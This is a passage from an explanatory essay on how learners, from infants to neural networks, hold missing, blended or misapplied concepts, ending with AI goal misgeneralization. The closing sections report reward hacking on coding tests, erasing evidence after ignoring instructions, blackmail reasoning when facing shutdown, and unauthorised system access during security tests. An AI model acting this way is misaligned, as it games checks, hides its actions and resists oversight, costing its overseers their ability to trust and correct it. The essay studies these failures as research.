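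Diamond (1998), in *Understanding the A-not-B Error*, argues that weak memory can't fully explain the error, because some babies reach for A when the toy is visible at B under a clear cover. In her view, babies need both to remember the toy and to hold back a rewarded movement. Munakata and colleagues had questioned this evidence a year earlier. In one experiment with a third hiding place, babies who reached to the wrong place for a visible toy chose the third place as often as the old one, so their mistakes may have been random. Munakata and colleagues also noted that babies make the error after only watching someone hide and reveal the toy at A, which is hard to explain by a habit of reaching.

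Neither side can easily explain why the number of A trials matters so little. Diamond reports that babies are no more likely to make the error after five A trials than after three, although they repeat it for longer after eight or more. She admits that this is a problem for her own theory.

The disagreement resembles the one about whether children who fail the counter task have a weak grasp of number or can't suppress the length rule. If a child's answer depends on which of two influences is stronger, each explanation describes one side of the same comparison. Researchers can still find out how much each influence changes with age by varying the delay while keeping the A trials the same, and vice versa.

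### Concepts that separate gradually

Blending can also be a matter of degree. *Connectionist models of development* (Munakata and McClelland, 2003) describes a network that learned facts about particular birds, fish, trees and flowers, including that a pine tree has no leaves (needles did not count as leaves). Early in training, the network treated the pine like any other item, giving "has leaves" an activation of about 0.45, roughly the proportion of all the items in its training that had leaves.

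Then the network began to separate plants from animals. Most of the plants had leaves, so learning this distinction raised the activation of "leaves" for the pine to about 0.65 and made the answer more clearly wrong. The activation fell only when the network learned to distinguish the pine from other plants. There was no single moment at which one concept became two.

Children may separate weight from density in a similar way, which would fit the mixed answers that many five-year-olds gave about steel and aluminium blocks. The network shows that small changes in connections could produce such a history, but we can't tell from it whether children's concepts actually change like this.

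### Old intuitions that remain

A learner may also have two complete but incompatible ideas. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, asked 150 university students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements had the same answer in science and in everyday intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others had opposite answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true even though the sun appears to move.

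In all ten subjects, from astronomy and fractions to genetics and heat, the students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. A general tendency to answer "false" can't explain this, because the conflicting statements included both true ones that sound wrong and false ones that sound right. The students still answered most of the conflicting statements correctly, so they evidently had the scientific ideas. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that learning science doesn't erase the earlier theory.

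A delay is fairly weak evidence that someone still holds a whole theory, though. A student might hesitate because the sun looks as if it moves, or because people talk about sunrise, without keeping any childhood theory of astronomy. People may also have had less practice with the scientific facts that conflict with intuition. The delay shows that something still favours the old answer. To show that it is a theory, researchers would need to find people using the old idea to make new predictions, as students seemed to do when they had just heard the story of the green birds and went on explaining other animals' traits by need.

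A learner who has fully mastered a new idea may still sometimes slip if the old one remains, much as the children in Siegler's study sometimes went back to judging by length.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In each of these cases, at least one state could count as the concept, but some networks seem to solve problems without one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that answer short sums. They found a small share of the models' neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the probability of the answers that fit it. They didn't find a general procedure like the one children learn at school.

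For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond when the answer is between 150 and 179, and another when it ends in 8. Together they narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. A third neuron that responds to answers between 155 and 164 leaves only 158. No single neuron determines the answer. When the researchers disabled the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem, accuracy fell much more than when they disabled the same number of other important neurons.

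Whether such a model has a concept of subtraction depends on what we count as having one. No single state tracks the difference between two numbers, but the combination of neurons does, over some range. Calling the concept "missing" would be wrong, because the model often correctly answers subtraction problems it is unlikely to have memorised. Saying that the model "has the concept" would suggest that it can subtract any two numbers, but a collection of rules may have gaps. Describing which problems the rules cover is more informative than either label.

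These models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer in one step, without written working, so the finding is weak evidence of how a current model does a long calculation. It may still apply to single steps. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. The last-digit features were also active in quite different contexts, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number, which shows that a narrow rule can be widely used.

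### One label for several kinds of impossibility

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, August 2026) reports what might be a blended concept in a language model. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, sorted 85 statements into four kinds: coherent statements, contradictions ("entirely red and not red"), paradoxes ("This sentence is false") and open puzzles, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. It gave the expected label 55% of the time and answered "paradox" for 58 of the 85 statements.

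| Expected label | Statements | Called "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 (97%) |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Open puzzle | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 (47%) |

Lee suggests that the model detects that something is wrong with a statement more readily than it identifies what is wrong. This would parallel the child's single concept of heaviness. However, the model called coherent statements paradoxes almost as often as it did contradictions. If it had a single concept covering both contradiction and paradox, it should have applied the label to contradictions much more often than to coherent statements. A general tendency to use the word "paradox" would explain the middle of the table just as well. Some of the coherent statements were also odd, such as "The previous sentence is false" with no previous sentence.

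Lee also trained probes to separate coherent statements from the others. The best one had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on families of statements it hadn't trained on, while classifiers that used only wording or length did little better than chance. This suggests that the activations carry some information about coherence, but Lee had written every coherent statement as a comparison, so the probe may have picked up another difference between the two sets.

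None of the probes tested for a distinction between contradictions and paradoxes, so the study can't show that the model blends the two. If a probe for that distinction failed on new families of statements, while the same method found the distinction in a larger model, that would be some evidence of a blended concept. If the probe succeeded, the model would have the distinction but not use it when choosing a label. The study raises the possibility of blending, but 17 families and one small model are too little evidence to settle it.

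### Categories without human names

All of these tests start from a concept that people already have. A network could also rely on a property that predicts the answer well and has no name. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses this possibility for networks used in science. A "functional concept proxy" is a part of a network that does some of the work a concept does in human reasoning, but fails in circumstances where a real concept wouldn't. (Here "proxy" means a stand-in for a concept, not a noticeable property such as length.)

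Boge is reluctant to say that networks have concepts, even by a modest standard. One such standard comes from research on Alex, a parrot that could answer questions about the colour and shape of objects it had never seen. By this standard, a learner has a concept of red only if it also has concepts of another colour and of two contrasting properties of a different type, such as round and square, and can combine them. This is stricter than the working definition, which would allow a learner to have one concept in isolation.

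The "Hans" of the title is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended movements. Researchers often use the name for networks that succeed by a shortcut. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a property that matters but that no scientist has thought of. The example is AlphaFold2, which predicted two-thirds of the protein structures in a 2020 contest as accurately as experiments could measure them, but revealed little about how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

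For diagnosis, this means that an apparent proxy may be a better category than the target, and that some apparent blends may be single categories. "Horse or cow on a dark night" sounds like two things because English has no word for what they share. A network's category might be just as unified as ours even if we need an "or" to describe it.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a list of human concepts is incomplete. It gives the example of a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. As one distance gets shorter, the other should get longer. But both get shorter if the traveller, who is missing the concept of depth, goes deep enough underground.

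To look for such a concept in a network, they compare the directions of two known concepts, A and B, with a direction U that a sparse autoencoder has found. The three are "frustrated" if:

sign of similarity(A, B) ≠ sign of [similarity(A, U) × similarity(B, U)]

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 with each other and −0.6 with depth. The product of their similarities with depth is positive (0.36), but their similarity with each other is negative, so depth frustrates the pair. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat world, the average frustration was higher in the round one (p = 0.005). Frustration distinguished the two worlds only when the measure of similarity gave more weight to directions that affected the network's answer, and not when ordinary similarity was used (p = 0.12).

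Three quantities can all be negatively related without contradiction, although Parisini and colleagues call frustration a contradiction. For example, more time spent working, sleeping or playing leaves less for the other two. Frustration is better treated as a clue that a direction deserves a closer look. Someone still has to work out what the direction tracks. In the simulations, the researchers already knew the answer. They report that the method also works on language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the known ones related to each other.

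### Which diagnoses need restating

Blended, partial and competing concepts have the least effect on the diagnosis of a misunderstood question, because a clearer question should help however strong or weak the learner's concept is. The other diagnoses, such as a missing or misapplied concept, are clear in extreme cases but otherwise have to be given as a measured degree.

| Diagnosis | Clear case | Question of degree |
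|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | No sign of the concept in any context, by methods that find it in other learners | How weak or short-lived would a state have to be for these tests to miss it? |
| Blended concept | Each property distorts answers about the other, even on the simplest tasks | How far has the learner separated the two, and on which tasks? |
| Misapplied concept | The learner answers by the target as soon as the proxy is removed | How strong is the target compared with the proxy in this context? |
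| Collection of narrow rules | Success where a rule applies and failure just outside its range | What share of cases do the rules cover? |

Of these, the diagnosis of misapplication is least affected when concepts are blended or partial. The bird classifier did well once the background was plain grey, and that finding holds whether or not its concept of a waterbird is exactly ours. The diagnosis of a missing concept is most affected, because it strictly means that the concept is absent in every context and at every strength. Seven-month-olds would seem to lack the concept of a lasting object if judged only by which toys they retrieve, but studies of how long babies look at impossible events found signs of it in much younger ones.

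Researchers can put a rough number on the competition between target and proxy by changing one at a time:

target's share = effect of target / (effect of target + effect of proxy)

Suppose that adding a counter to a row without changing its length makes a child 40 percentage points more likely to say the row has more, and that lengthening the row without adding a counter makes the child 20 points more likely to say so. Number then accounts for 40/60, or 67%, of the combined effect. This share depends on the size of the changes. Stretching the row twice as far might raise the effect of length to 40 points and lower number's share to 50%. The share therefore describes a child in a particular task, and a fair comparison between two children, or two models, has to use the same changes for both.

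## When an AI system pursues the wrong aim

A system that acts can go wrong in the same two ways as one that answers questions. A game-playing program may pursue the wrong aim because nothing inside it represents the aim its designers intended, or it may represent that aim but choose its moves based on a proxy.

Either way the program can be skilful, which separates the problem from ordinary incompetence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. They trained *agents*, networks that choose actions, by rewarding them for reaching a goal. To tell a wrong aim from a lack of skill, they compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following fixed reactions with no destination. If both are equally likely beforehand:

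p(aim | path) = p(path | aim) / (p(path | aim) + p(path | no aim))

The measure was 0.9999 both for an agent that went to the goal's old position and for one that found the new position. It was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The measure can detect that an agent has an aim, but not why the aim is wrong.

### Running past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The coin is the target and the right-hand direction is the proxy. None of the training levels was a conflict item, so running right earned as much as going for the coin.

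The agent still collects many coins because they lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game of the same name, an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent got the coin more often than that, so seeing the coin may have had some effect on its path.

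They also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the critic seems to have learned a different proxy from the one that controls the agent's moves.

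None of this settles whether the agent represents the coin. The table lists tests that would help.

| Test | If the agent has a concept of the coin | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to find the coin in levels where its position varies | The probe does better than one trained on an untrained network | It does no better |
| Swap in activations from a level that differs only in where the coin is | The agent's path changes in some levels | The path stays the same |
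| Train the agent further on a few levels with the coin in random places | It learns much faster than an agent that learned to run right in levels without coins | It learns no faster |

The comparisons matter because the coin is in the picture the agent receives, so even an untrained network's activations contain some information about it.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a set of 100,000 levels, the number used in *CoinRun*, 2% would be 2,000 levels. Those agents met conflict items throughout their training, so the result shows that an agent can learn to go for the coin, but not that the original agent already tracked it.

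### An agent that tracks the cheese and sometimes ignores it

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely inside another of these agents, which had to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The researchers then tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, in which it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The cheese's distance from the fork and from the corner helped predict which way the agent would go.

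About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids that work like rough maps of the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers could see activity where the cheese was. They replaced those 11 grids with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These 11 grids therefore affect the path mainly through the cheese's position.

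Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a different part of the maze, though steering it to places far from the route to the corner was harder. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

This agent comes close to a clear case of a misapplied concept. An internal state tracks the cheese across many mazes and guides the agent in most of them, but in others the agent's tendency to go to the corner is stronger. The same diagnosis may not hold for CoinRun. The cheese moved around within its 25 squares during training, so tracking it was useful, whereas the coin was always at the end of the level.

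An agent can track the cheese without knowing that its designers wanted it to reach the cheese. The agents could learn about their designers' wishes only from rewards, and in CoinRun the rewards fit two aims equally well.

### Language models that exploit a test

A lack of information about what people intended is a less convincing explanation when a language model pursues the wrong aim, because its training text contains a great deal about what people want and what they regard as cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, contrasts language models with an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no information about what people meant the game to be about.

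METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code. Its code instead looked up the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and disabled the step needed to time it properly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

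METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real consequences. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had used an exploit of this kind, so the instructions were apparently clear enough for people.

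Newer models have also ignored direct instructions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one of Anthropic's agents used a workaround after being told not to. A model from OpenAI ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. This erasure, an action rather than an answer to a question, suggests that something in the model distinguished what it had done from what it was supposed to do, although a model could also have learned to hide evidence as a habit.

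Similar reasoning appears in tests where a model reads a company's emails, learns that someone is about to shut it down, and finds material it could use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that wrote that using the material "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its assigned goal justified using it.

### Why a correct judgement may not guide action

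Answering questions is behaviour, so by the working definition these judgements are some evidence that the models have a concept of what the user wants. They are much weaker evidence that the concept can control what a model does during a task.

One possible reason is that o3 didn't compare its plan with the user's wishes until METR asked its question, after the plan was written. o3 could also have learned from text that people call tampering with a test "cheating", without that judgement influencing how it writes code. Similarly, models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

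The question might also have led o3 to answer "no". The model defended its exploits on some tasks, so it didn't always object, but a fairer check would be to ask the same question about an honest plan for the same task.

A model might also misread the situation. METR suggests that o3 may have treated some tasks as games where finding an unusual solution was part of the challenge. An instruction not to cheat should correct that, unless the model doesn't consider its plan cheating.

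What a model leaves unsaid is no better a guide. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into ordinary language. They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6's activations indicated that it took the situation to be a test, although its output never mentioned this.

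A better test would be to find a state that tracks the user's objection while the model is still choosing a plan, and then strengthen it. If the state can guide action, the model should exploit fewer flaws in ordinary tasks but still look for them when the user has asked it to find weaknesses in the scoring program. A model that had only become more cautious would stop looking for flaws even when asked to find them.

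### Better examples or a stronger link to conduct

If a system has no concept of the aim, its training needs cases in which following the proxy doesn't achieve the aim, but these don't have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later found them anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found, however, that the maze agents kept using location as a proxy until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

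If a model has the concept but doesn't act on it, more examples of good conduct may help less than training that connects the concept to the model's choices. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They measured how often the model behaved badly in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

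| Training examples | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of advice are the most informative. In them the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion, so the model couldn't just copy the right action. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the examples itself, given instructions and sections of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document about how Claude should behave. The model must therefore have already been capable of much of what the examples taught, which is evidence that it had misapplied the concept rather than lacked it.

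But the constitution may have taught the model something new. Before training, the model rewrote each piece of advice to better fit the relevant section. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The researchers also lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on a combination of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. They regard the constitution as new knowledge for the model.

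The researchers think the model took the scenarios for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model had learned how Claude should act but didn't always apply this to the character it was playing.

All three scenarios reward a model for holding back. Adding reversed pairs would show whether the model had just stopped taking any initiative. In these pairs, the right response to the second scenario is a bold but legitimate step, such as reporting a danger.

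Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the effects of training carried over beyond the test. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks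 already measure, and training may transfer less well when nobody can specify the failure in advance.

It is also unclear whether training on reasons would stop models from exploiting tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect it to prevent a model from learning exploits that its training rewards. METR warns that penalising every exploit a monitoring program catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The model would then be pursuing a different proxy, avoiding detection rather than getting a high score. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those instead.

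A model's task may bias its judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one partly to poor security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. A model willing to do harm may judge the act correctly and go ahead anyway, whereas motivated reasoning changes the judgement. Researchers could look for the difference by asking a model to assess the same act twice, once as its own next step and once in a record of another system's work. If it objected only to the other system's act, getting it to act on its judgement more consistently wouldn't be enough, because that judgement would still be biased towards the task.
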